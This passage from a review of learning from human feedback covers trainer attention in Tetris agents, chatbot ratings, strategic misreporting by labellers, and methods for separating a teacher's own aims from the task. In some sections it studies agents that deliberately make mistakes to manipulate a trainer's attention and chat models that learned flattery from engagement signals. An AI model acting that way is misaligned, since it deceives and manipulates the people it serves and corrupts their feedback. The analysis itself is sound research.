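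Both groups responded often, perhaps because the instructions told them to press a key if a move was good or bad. In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it was necessary, and the comparable group gave less feedback. Whether a trainer stays silent therefore depends partly on the instructions.

The second experiment tested whether an agent could win back a trainer's attention by playing badly. For 19 people, the agent always made the move with the highest predicted score. For 30 others, it became more likely to choose worse moves when feedback became less frequent. It reacted quickly, because a single move without feedback after a long run of feedback cut the measured feedback frequency from 1 to 0.2. Another 30 people trained agents that copied the pattern of bad moves from someone in the second group, so these agents also played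 badly, but not in response to their own trainers.

The agents that always made their best move learned to play better than those that reacted to their trainers (p = 0.015) and those that copied the pattern (p = 0.024). Every agent made its best moves in the test games, so deliberate errors in training can't directly explain the difference. Knox and colleagues suggest that feedback on bad moves taught the agents to tell mediocre moves apart, which doesn't much help an agent looking for the best one. Or the bad moves may have frustrated trainers and made their feedback worse.

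Across all participants, the bad moves did not significantly increase feedback. A further analysis included only trainers whose agents consistently cleared more than ten lines a game, since an agent that already plays badly can't get noticeably worse on purpose. In this subset, people whose agents reacted to them gave the most feedback, but the difference from the first group was only marginally significant (p < 0.1).

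Knox and colleagues conclude from this that misbehaviour and attention are causally linked, which seems too strong. The subset kept 16 of the 19 people in the first group but only 10 of 30 in each of the others, partly because excluding one person also excluded their match. Those who managed to train a misbehaving agent may have been unusually attentive to begin with.

### Showing trainers a number

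Li, Whiteson and colleagues, in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, tried to hold trainers' attention with a bar chart above the Tetris board. They analysed data from 51 volunteers, who trained TAMER agents online for as long as they liked over seven days, which made boredom more likely than in a supervised session. One group saw no chart, one saw how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and one saw how uncertain the agent was about each move.

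The uncertainty measure was high when the board looked unlike any the trainer had already given feedback on, so pressing either key would lower it.

| Chart | People | Extra training time | Extra feedback | Lines per game at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Performance | 16 | 2.2 times more | 1.7 times more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 times more | 3.9 times more | 645.1 |

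Both charts increased training time and feedback, but neither led to a statistically significant difference in agent performance from the group without a chart (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24). Li and colleagues conclude that the performance chart improved the agents and the uncertainty chart made them worse. The averages are consistent with this, but it is safer to conclude that nearly four times more feedback brought no detectable improvement.

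Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty chart gave people a second goal, shrinking the bar. To see whether this could explain the results, they added random presses to the feedback from the group without a chart, on moves that those trainers had left unscored. With random presses on 25% of such moves, the simulated agents ended up about as good as those in the uncertainty group and, on average, about as uncertain. After the agents had stopped improving, random presses on 50% matched the uncertainty better, as if trainers had become more distracted by then.

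A match like this shows only that the explanation is possible. The random presses added only noise, but a trainer who shrank the bar with praise alone would also teach the agent that mediocre moves are good.

### An agent that can influence its trainer

The designers of these Tetris agents decided in advance how they would try to influence people. An agent could also learn to do so if attention affected its reward. Imagine a bored trainer who praises only 10% of good moves with +1. A mistake gets her attention, so she punishes it with −1 and then praises 90% of the next four good moves. An agent that counts silence as 0 earns 0.1 per move by never making a mistake, and

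(−1 + 4 × 0.9) / 5 = 0.52

per move by making one mistake in every five. If it looks far enough ahead, it will learn to make mistakes on purpose.

TAMER agents have no such incentive, because they consider only the feedback for the next move. A learner that treats praise as evidence about the task, rather than something to collect, doesn't have it either. But a designer who judges a training interface by how much feedback it attracts could make the same error as the far-sighted agent. Li and colleagues' uncertainty chart would rank best of the three by that measure, because it attracted the most feedback.

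Knox and colleagues say that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not necessarily do so, and that designers should weigh the benefit against the human effort required. They suggest that an agent might ask for help only when it lacks confidence. Given Li and colleagues' results, the measure of confidence should not rise when the trainer presses keys at random.

### People who rate chatbots

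Chatbot users give feedback even less often than Cobot's users did. *Reading Between the Lines* examined a programming assistant called Cider Chat, whose users could give each reply a thumbs up or down.

 

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that 372 users held about 6,300 conversations with a chatbot over nine weeks. They rated about 200 of its roughly 36,000 replies, or 0.6%.

The few users who respond may not be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses thumbs ratings of the chatbot Claude to follow trends over time, and warns that people may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. Other users may never find the feedback button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), Frik, Bernd and colleagues reviewed feedback tools in 32 products, asked 24 experts at eBay to evaluate some of them, and tested their own prototype with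 13 eBay users. Common problems with existing tools included hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording and little attention to what users gained from responding.

Typed feedback is more plentiful than clicked feedback, but it is biased in its own way. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) labelled feedback in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. Negative feedback was frequent in later messages and positive feedback was rare, whereas trainers in Sophie's Kitchen gave more praise than criticism. Satisfied users may have moved on to their next question or left.

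*Learning through Discernment* (2026) has a language model score a reply only if it first judges the user's reaction to be a clear verdict on the result. Silence, sarcasm, moving on without a word and thanking the assistant for its effort don't count as clear. This avoids mistaking silence for approval, but the system learns only from people who say what they think.

There is less evidence on why people respond. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users and found that some gave feedback to comment on their particular use of the system (94 people) or to suggest new features (73), neither of which a thumbs up or down can convey. These motives are self-reported, and the survey did not test how they affected a learned reward.

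Companies sometimes choose a feedback signal because it correlates with engagement. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains on heart emojis that users attach to replies, partly because they correlate with measures such as whether users come back. A heart may mean that the reply was useful, funny or kind, but all three count the same in training.

Nie and colleagues give the most detailed account of what can go wrong, from their work on Meta's social chat characters. They trained models on data from real users to predict whether a reply would get a thumbs up, or whether the user would write again within ten minutes. In a small study, both predictions agreed well with the reward model they had trained on annotators' rankings, but they still found the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

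Users often gave a thumbs up to a character's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so the model learned to favour long answers over questions. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, when characters say thank you and good night. Approval of the whole conversation was therefore attributed to its last message, and the model learned to predict approval from flattery. The share of positive reactions also varied between uses such as romantic role-play and making images, so a model could predict reactions from the type of use rather than the quality of the reply.

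Nie and colleagues give no figures for these individual biases, but a similar problem has appeared in ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-4o had made the chatbot excessively flattering. According to Frik and colleagues, the company said one cause was an additional reward signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Meta used predictions of thumbs ratings and continued chats only to help rank candidate replies for training. It tested each new model on randomly chosen users for seven days. Seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement, with gains of up to 19.4% in engagement depth. A week may be too short to distinguish lasting interest from novelty, which was the difficulty with Cobot. Engagement kept growing over nine months, but users got a new model every few weeks.

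## Teachers who misreport to steer the result

Companies that train chatbots usually combine feedback from many people. A teacher who knows this may give exaggerated answers she doesn't believe in order to pull the combined result closer to what she wants. A bored or curious trainer, by contrast, still reports what she feels.

### Means and medians

Suppose three teachers are setting the delivery robot's top speed. They want 2, 4 and 9 kilometres per hour, and the system takes the mean, which is 5. If the third teacher reports 21 instead of 9, the mean rises to 9, the speed she wants. If the system took the median, or middle value, the result would be 4 whether she reported 9, 21 or 1,000.

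She can't gain by reporting a low speed either, since anything below 4 would lower the median. The teacher who wants 4 already has it. The one who wants 2 could change the result only by reporting more than 4, which would raise it. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that honest reporting is always a best choice for each teacher, whatever the others report. (This assumes that everyone prefers speeds closer to her own ideal.)

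Restricting reports to a range does not make the mean strategyproof. If the system accepts only speeds from 0 to 10, the first teacher reports 0, the third reports 10, and the second, who wants 4, reports 2 to bring the mean to 4. Nobody can then do better by changing her report. The robot's speed is the same as with the median, but all three reports are false, and a learner that treated them as true would infer the wrong preferred speed for every teacher.

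The median's drawback is that it ignores how far a report is from the others. It would stay at 4 even if the third teacher had a good reason to need 21.

### Lying in comparisons

Annotators who compare answers can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, someone who prefers one answer by 1 unit of reward picks it 73% of the time. If she picks it 98% of the time instead, the learner infers a preference of about 4 units. She can exaggerate this way without misreporting which answer she prefers, because she only has to pick it more consistently. Her choices then look the same as those of a careful annotator with a strong preference.

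A teacher can also lie about the order of her preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that annotators can have a reason to do this, because standard preference learning ranks options by the share of pairwise comparisons they win (the Borda count). In the earlier example, three of the five teachers ranked the routes A, C, B and the other two ranked them C, B, A, and the robot took C. Suppose the three now claim to prefer B to C. C's share of wins drops from 70% to 40%, A's stays at 60%, and the robot takes A.

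But the other two can respond by claiming to rank the routes B, C, A. B then wins 70% of its comparisons. The robot therefore takes B, the route with the lowest payoff, even though nobody honestly ranks it first.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, including rules that choose any option that beats every other one head to head. If teachers answer honestly, such a rule picks A. Sometimes majority preferences form a loop, so no such option exists and teachers may again gain by lying.

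### One labeller against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much damage this can do. In its model, each of k labellers has a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or quietness. Each answers n comparisons according to the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic labeller picks false weights and answers every comparison as if they were hers. The designers want to maximise social welfare, the labellers' combined return under their true weights.

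Kleine Buening and colleagues first show that existing methods are not strategyproof. Suppose Ann cares only about speed and Ben only about quietness, each with a weight of 1. The robot can drive steadily, which scores 1/2 on each feature, or fast, which scores 3/4 on speed and 0 on quietness. If both report honestly, a method that maximises combined return chooses steady driving, which scores 1 in total. But if Ann claims to dislike quietness as much as she likes speed, her reported weight on quietness cancels Ben's, and the robot drives fast. Ann's return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0.

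Another method, MaxMin-RLHF, is meant to protect minorities by maximising the return of whoever is worst off. Ann can exploit this by appearing to be the worst off. Suppose Ben now gives both features a weight of 1/2. Steady driving gives each of them a return of 1/2, and fast driving gives Ann 3/4 and Ben 3/8, so the method selects steady driving. If Ann tells the same lie as before, her return from steady driving appears to be 0, and the method selects fast driving instead.

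A single liar can cause far greater losses. To illustrate the construction in the proof, suppose ten labellers want punctual deliveries, each with a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh wants only to hear a certain tune, with a weight of 1. One policy scores 9.99 on punctuality and 0 on everything else. The other scores 0.01 on the tune and 10 on flashing blue lights, which nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeller claims to care only about blue lights, with a weight of 1, the second policy appears to be worth 10 and narrowly wins. She gains 0.01, and the others lose a total of 9.99.

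Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one labeller who lies about her preferences can reduce social welfare almost to zero, no matter how high it could have been. This is a worst case that requires unusual conditions. She has to know roughly what the other labellers want, be willing to ruin the result for a tiny gain, and find a policy that combines what she wants with a large amount of something irrelevant. The proof does not estimate how often real labellers are in this position.

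### The price of strategyproofness

A strategyproof algorithm would remove the incentive to misreport. But according to the paper's main negative result, any such algorithm achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible social welfare, where k is the number of labellers.

The proof relies on a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in the 1970s. If a voting rule can select any of three or more options and is strategyproof for every possible set of rankings, it must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter always gets her favourite. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct reward-learning problems that work like elections, in which each labeller values her first choice at 1, her second at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.

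Suppose one of ten labellers is the dictator, and her second choice is everyone else's first. Her favourite gives the group a total welfare of about 1, while her second choice gives almost 10. An algorithm that always achieved more than one tenth of the best possible welfare could not be a dictatorship, so by the voting theorem it could not be strategyproof.

Choosing the dictator by lottery doesn't help. If ten labellers have different favourites but share a second choice, each favourite can have a total value of about 1 and the shared choice almost 10, yet the lottery never selects the shared choice. The paper extends the proof to all randomised algorithms.

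The voting theorem applies when people might rank the options in any order. It doesn't apply to choosing the median speed, because speeds lie on a line and each teacher prefers speeds closer to her own ideal.

### A median of learned rewards

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose an algorithm called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which applies the median to reward weights. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeller's answers most probable. The algorithm works in three steps:

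1. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it considers every median weight that the margins of error allow.
3. It chooses the policy with the best return in the worst of these cases.

The guarantee assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then makes each feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if the median is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A labeller who likes speed can't turn a negative median positive by claiming to like speed even more. She may still exaggerate, but this does not weaken the paper's guarantee on social welfare.

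This assumption lets the algorithm avoid the 1/k limit, but it is strong. A faster robot is often noisier, and even Ann and Ben's choice between two driving styles violates the assumption. In the election-like problems behind the negative result, choosing one option means giving up all the others.

Even when the assumption holds, the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimated weights can flip the sign of a median. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms, a labeller gains at most

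κ√(d/n)

by lying, where d is the number of features. The number κ is larger when her comparisons reveal little about some of the possible policies. It has to account for all of them, and not just the best, because a lie could push the robot towards any policy. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

The algorithm's shortfall in social welfare, again leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most about

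√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

where the second term also depends on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. The first term is the cost of using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as labellers join. The second grows, so if the number of labellers doubles, each must answer four times as many comparisons to keep it constant.

The first term also relies on the median approaching the average in a large group. That is reasonable if labellers' weights are spread symmetrically. But suppose 60% of them give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it 10. The average is 3.4, while the median stays at −1 however many people join, so the robot avoids a feature that would increase social welfare.

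The paper also extends its guarantees to tasks with many steps, but it covers only rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. This excludes the neural networks that companies use as reward models.

### Payments and limits on influence

Economists often deal with misreporting by charging people for the effect of their reports. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers groups that each submit a reward model to a company, which trains a language model to maximise their total welfare. It shows that without payments, groups can gain by misreporting in most circumstances. For example, a group can understate how much it likes another answer so that the model gives its favourite more often. Payments might work between businesses that share a model, but it is harder to imagine charging chatbot users for their ratings.

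Another approach is to tolerate some manipulation but limit its effect. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) design a method that limits how much a group can gain by lying, with the limit depending on the group's share of the population. The method estimates these shares from the comparisons and gives each group influence in proportion. In the example with five teachers, a perfectly proportional robot would take A on 60% of trips and C on 40%, and earn 9.6 on average instead of 10. Learning separately for each user, as Cobot did, also reduces what people can gain by outvoting others, at least when the users are not in the same room.

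### What paid annotators have reason to do

To steer a model, an annotator needs a stake in how it behaves, some idea of how the company combines answers, and enough influence to change the result. A contractor who labels a small share of the data and never uses the model may have none of these. She has a more ordinary reason to give poor answers, since careful work takes time.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) model an annotator who gives some comparisons her full attention and answers the rest by flipping a coin. They distinguish her from annotators who misreport to sway the result, as in an earlier model by Hao and Duan. Strategic misreporting can reverse a learned preference, whereas coin flips only weaken it. For example, if a teacher who would honestly choose A over C 73% of the time flips a coin on half her comparisons, she chooses A only 62% of the time,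 and A's inferred reward advantage shrinks from 1 to about 0.5.

Companies can catch annotators who answer at random by checking whether their answers are consistent, or by mixing in "golden questions" with known answers. Neither check is much use against an annotator who is trying to steer the result, because she can lie consistently and only on questions where the answer isn't obvious.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested such questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Some of these checks were real comparisons on which a reward model was very confident. Others contained an easily spotted instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared how accurately people who passed every check and people who failed at least one answered the remaining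 questions. The gap was larger for the real comparisons, so these were better at identifying careful annotators.

The experiment varied the type of check but not the pay, so it can't show that a bonus makes people more careful, and the paper addresses that only in theory. If annotators always made the same effort, adding golden questions would quickly make the pass-or-fail result almost certain. But an annotator who is sure of her bonus can ease off until she runs a real risk of losing it, so the variance of the result falls only slightly faster than 1/√n, where n is now the number of golden questions.

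Golden questions may also encourage misreporting. If an annotator's bonus depends on matching a reward model's confident predictions, she has a reason to give the answer she thinks the company expects, even when she disagrees. A similar problem could arise with unpaid users. *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who prefer the better model's answers. This should discount careless clicks, but it could also discount users who honestly like the weaker model's style.

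### People who know they are training a machine

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence that people change their behaviour to influence what a system learns. The researchers analysed data from 657 people who listened to songs on a custom music player. After a warm-up session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The first group used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as the second. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the recommendations can't explain the difference.

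People who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who thought the study was about the general public's taste. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they tried to influence recommendations on real platforms. Some ignored songs they liked so that they wouldn't hear too many similar ones.

That last habit is misreporting, because the platform will infer that the listener doesn't like the song. Pressing "like" more often isn't necessarily misreporting, since it may just express a real preference more clearly. In both cases people were shaping their own recommendations, so they had no reason to exaggerate in order to outweigh anyone else.

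In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. Across five studies, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found that people changed their choices in this game when they knew they were training an AI. In an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, they reported that participants gave up some of their earnings to train an AI to be fair. A learner that treated these choices as ordinary play would overestimate how much money people usually sacrifice to punish an unfair offer.

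But the participants may not have been thinking about the AI's future behaviour. The researchers didn't ask about motives, and in an article from Washington University in St. Louis, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The players in these experiments also weren't competing with other teachers who wanted a different AI, unlike the teacher in the speed example, who knows that the system will average her report with those of people who disagree.

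Some people may misreport simply to damage a system. Limiting how much any one person can change the result helps against them too.

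## Methods for separating the task from the teacher's own aims

The median rule limits how much any one teacher can influence a robot, whatever her reasons, but it limits honest teachers just as much. Designers who want to use more of what teachers know can use feedback only to choose where the robot explores, infer a teacher's aim together with the task reward, model the differences among teachers, or communicate with the teacher directly.

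| Approach | What it needs | What it corrects | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use feedback only to guide exploration | A goal the designers already know | Own aims that would distort the final policy | Exploration can be very slow, and the goal cannot come from the teacher |
| Infer the aim with the reward | Repeated choices by one person and a formula for each possible aim | Aims that lead to different choices from the task | A motive missing from the list looks like one that is on it |
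| Model differences among teachers | Answers from many people, preferably with a record of who gave them | Averages that hide disagreement | An aim that everyone shares stays hidden |
| Ask or inform the teacher | Her time and a well-chosen question | Gaps and misunderstandings she can put right | A consistent own aim may never prompt a question |

### Letting people guide only the search

A reward does two jobs in reinforcement learning. It defines the best behaviour, and it leads the agent towards that behaviour during training. Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, separate these jobs in a method called Human Guided Exploration, which uses feedback only to lead the agent. The designers specify the goal in advance, such as a finished stack of blocks, and training then repeats four steps:

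1. A person looks at two states the robot has reached and picks the one closer to the goal.
2. A neural network uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these answers into an estimated distance f from each state to the goal.
3. The robot picks a state it has reached before, with probability proportional to exp(−αf), goes there and then moves at random.
4. The policy learns from everything the robot did, without using the person's answers.

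The last step uses hindsight relabelling. If the robot sets out for a customer's door but ends up in the garden, its actions are still an example of how to reach the garden. The program records them as such and trains the policy to imitate them whenever the garden is the goal. As the robot explores further, it learns to reach more places, eventually including the door.

A teacher might keep rating a dead-end corridor as closer to the door than the hallway that really leads there, because she wants to see what is in the corridor. If a learner treated her answers as reward, the robot might end up staying in the corridor. With Human Guided Exploration, the robot only wastes time there. If her answers make the corridor look 3 units closer than the hallway, the robot explores from the corridor 20 times as often as from the hallway at α = 1, and 400 times as often at α = 2. It should still find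 the door eventually, but this could take a very long time.

Torne and colleagues tested the method with simulated teachers on four object-handling tasks and two mazes. It eventually performed as well as a version that was always given the best place to explore from. It also did better than agents that explored for novelty and agents that used human comparisons as a reward. Adding random errors to the teachers' answers slowed learning but did not prevent it.

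Torne and colleagues then collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries for a simulated kitchen task. The robot learned better from these than from either simulated answers or 1,670 comparisons by four people. They take this as a sign that variety among teachers does no harm, though the larger group also gave 60% more answers. After five demonstrations of each task, a real robot learned to pick up and place an object from about 130 comparisons over 20 hours, and to draw from 150 comparisons over 6 hours.

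These teachers had no assigned aim of their own, and random errors are easier to handle than a consistent bias towards one corridor. The method also learns only how to reach places, so if routes A, B and C all led to the same door, it would not learn that A earns the most.

In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), Torne and colleagues describe a later version that doesn't require anyone to reset the robot between attempts. *CueLearner* (2025) also uses human feedback to get exploration started, but tests this mostly with simulated teachers. *OHP-RL* (2026) gives up the strict separation and lets human preferences influence the robot's policy directly, with a weight that varies from state to state. On a bell-pressing task, the robot succeeded every time with the varying weight and 76% of the time with a fixed one. The weight is highest at bottlenecks,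 where guidance helps most, so a teacher's own aim could also do the most damage there.

### Inferring the aim and the reward together

When the goal has to come from the teacher, the learner can treat the teacher's own aim as another unknown. Suppose a robot starts by giving equal probability to two explanations for why a teacher often picks B over A. If she values B, she will pick it 80% of the time, however well she knows it. If she is seeking novelty, her chance of picking B will fall from 80% to 20% as it becomes familiar.

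While B is new, both explanations predict the same choices, so even a hundred early trips leave the odds where they were. Once B is familiar, a novelty-seeker refuses it 80% of the time and someone who values it refuses 20% of the time. Each refusal therefore multiplies the odds of novelty-seeking by four, and three refusals give

(0.8 / 0.2)³ = 64

The odds are now 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If she then picked B once, the odds would drop to 16 to 1.

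The robot can often act on much less evidence. If the teacher is seeking novelty, A is better by 4, as in the earlier examples. If she values B, the robot infers that B is better by 1.39. A therefore has the higher expected reward once the probability that she is seeking novelty exceeds 26%. A robot that initially gave novelty-seeking a 10% chance would pass that threshold after one refusal.

This works because the robot assumes that a route's value lasts while its novelty fades. Without such an assumption, the learner again faces the identifiability problem, in which any division between the task and the teacher's own aim fits the data.

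The robot can also be confidently wrong if the true explanation is not on its list. For example, a new driver who took B only to learn its reward would also stop taking it once she knew, so the robot could mistake her for a novelty-seeker. The designers could distinguish the two motives by telling her B's reward while the route is still new to her. A novelty-seeker would still have a reason to take B, unlike a driver who only wanted the information.

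The 64-to-1 figure also assumes that the three refusals are independent. If B was closed for roadworks that week, the refusals provide no evidence. And the robot needs several choices from the same person, including some after B has become familiar.

Tung and colleagues' prospect-theory learner, which estimated reward weights and risk attitudes together, is one existing system of this type. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) estimates the reward together with each teacher's reliability:

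P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−σ(x) × (r(1) − r(2))))

Here x is what the system knows about the teacher, and σ(x) is her reliability. She tends to pick the better answer if σ is positive and the worse answer if it is negative, and she picks at random if it is zero. According to the paper, r and σ are hard to estimate together. One reason, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, is that reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged.

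However, a reliability score cannot describe curiosity about B. The curious teacher prefers B to A but still prefers A to C. A negative σ would explain her choice of B over A, but it would also wrongly predict that she prefers C to A.

A more detailed teacher model is not necessarily safer, as Milli and Dragan found when they modelled deliberate teaching. Designers who add curiosity or risk to the model should use a task with a known reward to check that the addition improves the learned reward.

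### Modelling differences among teachers

Instead of giving each option a single score, the method in *Distributional Preference Learning* estimates a range of scores, to show how much the option's value depends on hidden context, such as who was judging. In the simplest version, each option's scores follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (a different σ from the one above):

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

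where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

If half the teachers are curious about B and value it at 11.4, while the other half value it at 6, the method would ideally give B a mean of 8.7 and a standard deviation of 2.7. If everyone values A at 10, A would have almost no spread. Designers can infer from B's wide spread that something they have not recorded affects how people judge it. They can also make the robot cautious by scoring each option at its 1st percentile, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. B then scores 2.4, and the robot avoids it.

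To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the paper uses

r² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average variance within options)

An r² near 1 means that the options explain almost all the variation in scores. The paper tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On the mixed data, without labels showing which standard applied, r² was 0.53. It was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 on the harmlessness data. A version of the method that did not assume bell curves gave 0.41, 0.63 and 0.53. The pattern is the same but the numbers are much lower, so r² is better for comparing datasets than for judging a single one. Random mistakes by raters also lower r².

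The paper then tested the models on prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful answer to the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The version without bell curves did so for 32.1% when it used average scores and 13.4% when it used the bottom 1% of each range. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Estimating the range therefore helped mostly by making it possible to be cautious about disagreement.

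Caution is sometimes the wrong response to disagreement. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are fairly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Ordinary preference learning therefore drops the information, although a minority badly needs it. Scoring by the bottom of the range wouldn't restore it, because the bottom of the range reflects the majority's mild dislike.

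The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average value of each option from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data. If every teacher is equally curious about B, there is also no disagreement to detect. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the Borda-count result to study what a crowd's preferences have in common. When everyone ranks one option above another, a reward model with enough data and no restrictions on its scores will do the same. This helps if everyone wants the robot to avoid collisions, but the model will also preserve a curiosity about B that every teacher shares.

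Some newer methods try to learn how preferences differ between people or situations. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes a population of different types of people and infers a new person's reward from a few of their comparisons. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) predicts the distribution of preferences in a particular situation. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of how people think humanitarian aid should be allocated, combines several sets of interpretable weights, and the influence of each set depends on recorded facts about the context.

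*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes the central idea of this work as treating differences among people as part of what the system should learn. This makes sense when people disagree about the task, but it is less helpful when teachers have aims of their own. A system that learns a separate reward for the curious driver may capture her curiosity accurately and still have no way to separate it from the task.

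### Asking and informing the teacher

A robot can also ask the teacher questions. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee past a laptop. The distance from the laptop varies between demonstrations. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been busy keeping the cup upright. In the paper's teacher model, demonstrations depend only on the product of how much she cares about a feature and how consistently she attends to it. When that product is close to zero, the robot cannot tell from the demonstrations which of the two factors is responsible.

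One method measures how much each feature varies across a teacher's demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to that feature. It picks the set of features the teacher most probably neglected, and the robot tells her, for example, that it is unsure how to handle the distance to the laptop. She then gives more demonstrations. The robot uses these to learn about the feature it named and the original ones to learn about everything else. In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five more, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features.

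Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave extra demonstrations with no guidance, after watching the robot's attempt, and after an explanation. On average, the demonstrations given after an explanation improved the learned reward by 0.021, while those given with no guidance made it worse by 0.018 and those given after watching the robot made it worse by 0.016. On this scale, 1 is the gap between the best and worst available trajectories.

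That improvement depended on how the learner weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even after an explanation. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, they no longer differed significantly. Merker and colleagues argue that the weighting is justified only after an explanation, because only then does the robot know what the person was concentrating on. This seems right, but it means the explanation may have helped mainly by indicating how the learner should interpret the demonstrations. People did not find the task less demanding with explanations, and only five of the 12 preferred them.

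The study does not show whether explanations can deal with teachers' own aims. The researchers told participants about all four objectives and asked them to focus on whatever the robot didn't understand. The robot's explanation always named the right feature, so the study also did not test whether the robot could identify that feature.

This method could easily miss a teacher's own aims. If a driver always takes route B, the robot will conclude from her consistency that her preference is clear, and ask nothing. If it did ask her to demonstrate how to handle unfamiliar streets, she might show her curiosity even more clearly. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. That first question would be more useful for separating a teacher's own aims from the task.

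Teachers can also mislead a robot by misjudging what it already knows. In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, Mirenzi and Admoni (2027) consider a household robot that several family members teach at different times. The teacher chooses which two examples to compare. A robot that chooses the pairs itself, without knowing the answer, gains at most one bit of information per comparison on average, enough to halve the remaining possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can sometimes choose a pair that rules out three-quarters of them, but she loses this advantage if she repeats what someone else has already taught.

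In this method, the robot shows the teacher a pair of examples to correct her beliefs about what it has learned. In simulations with four teachers taking turns, reaching a set accuracy took about 1.1 rounds per feature without these examples and 0.95 with them. It took 0.8 rounds when every teacher knew exactly what the robot had learned, and 1.6 when the robot chose the comparisons.

Mirenzi and Admoni also asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the true reward with these statements than with none, or with statements that only summarised what it believed. The effects were small (0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations). When Mirenzi and Admoni counted only the improvement from people's own turns, the statements were still better than none,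 but their advantage over the summaries was not statistically significant.

Participants saw a picture of the correct arrangement, so this study does not test teachers' own aims either. The method might still help with a trainer who praises the robot for trying something she mistakenly thinks is new. But letting teachers choose the comparisons gives their own aims more influence. A teacher who chooses pairs to make B look good could lead the robot to rule out the true reward faster than one who only answers the robot's questions.

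Choosing informative comparisons may not help if the system doesn't identify who is answering. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several methods for choosing them on crowdsourced labels. None did better than random selection, possibly because the labelers had different preferences.

### Whether to remove, keep or ask about an own aim

Even if the designers learn from one of these methods that a driver favours B because she is curious, they still have to decide how the robot should respond.

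The case for removing the driver's curiosity from the learned reward is strongest when someone else bears the consequences. A customer waiting for a parcel gains nothing from her interest in route B. The driver may gain nothing either, since she wanted to see the route herself and the robot will travel without her. Her choices once B is familiar, or on a task with a known reward, would help settle this. The designers could also ask her whether she would still send the robot down B if she never saw the trip.

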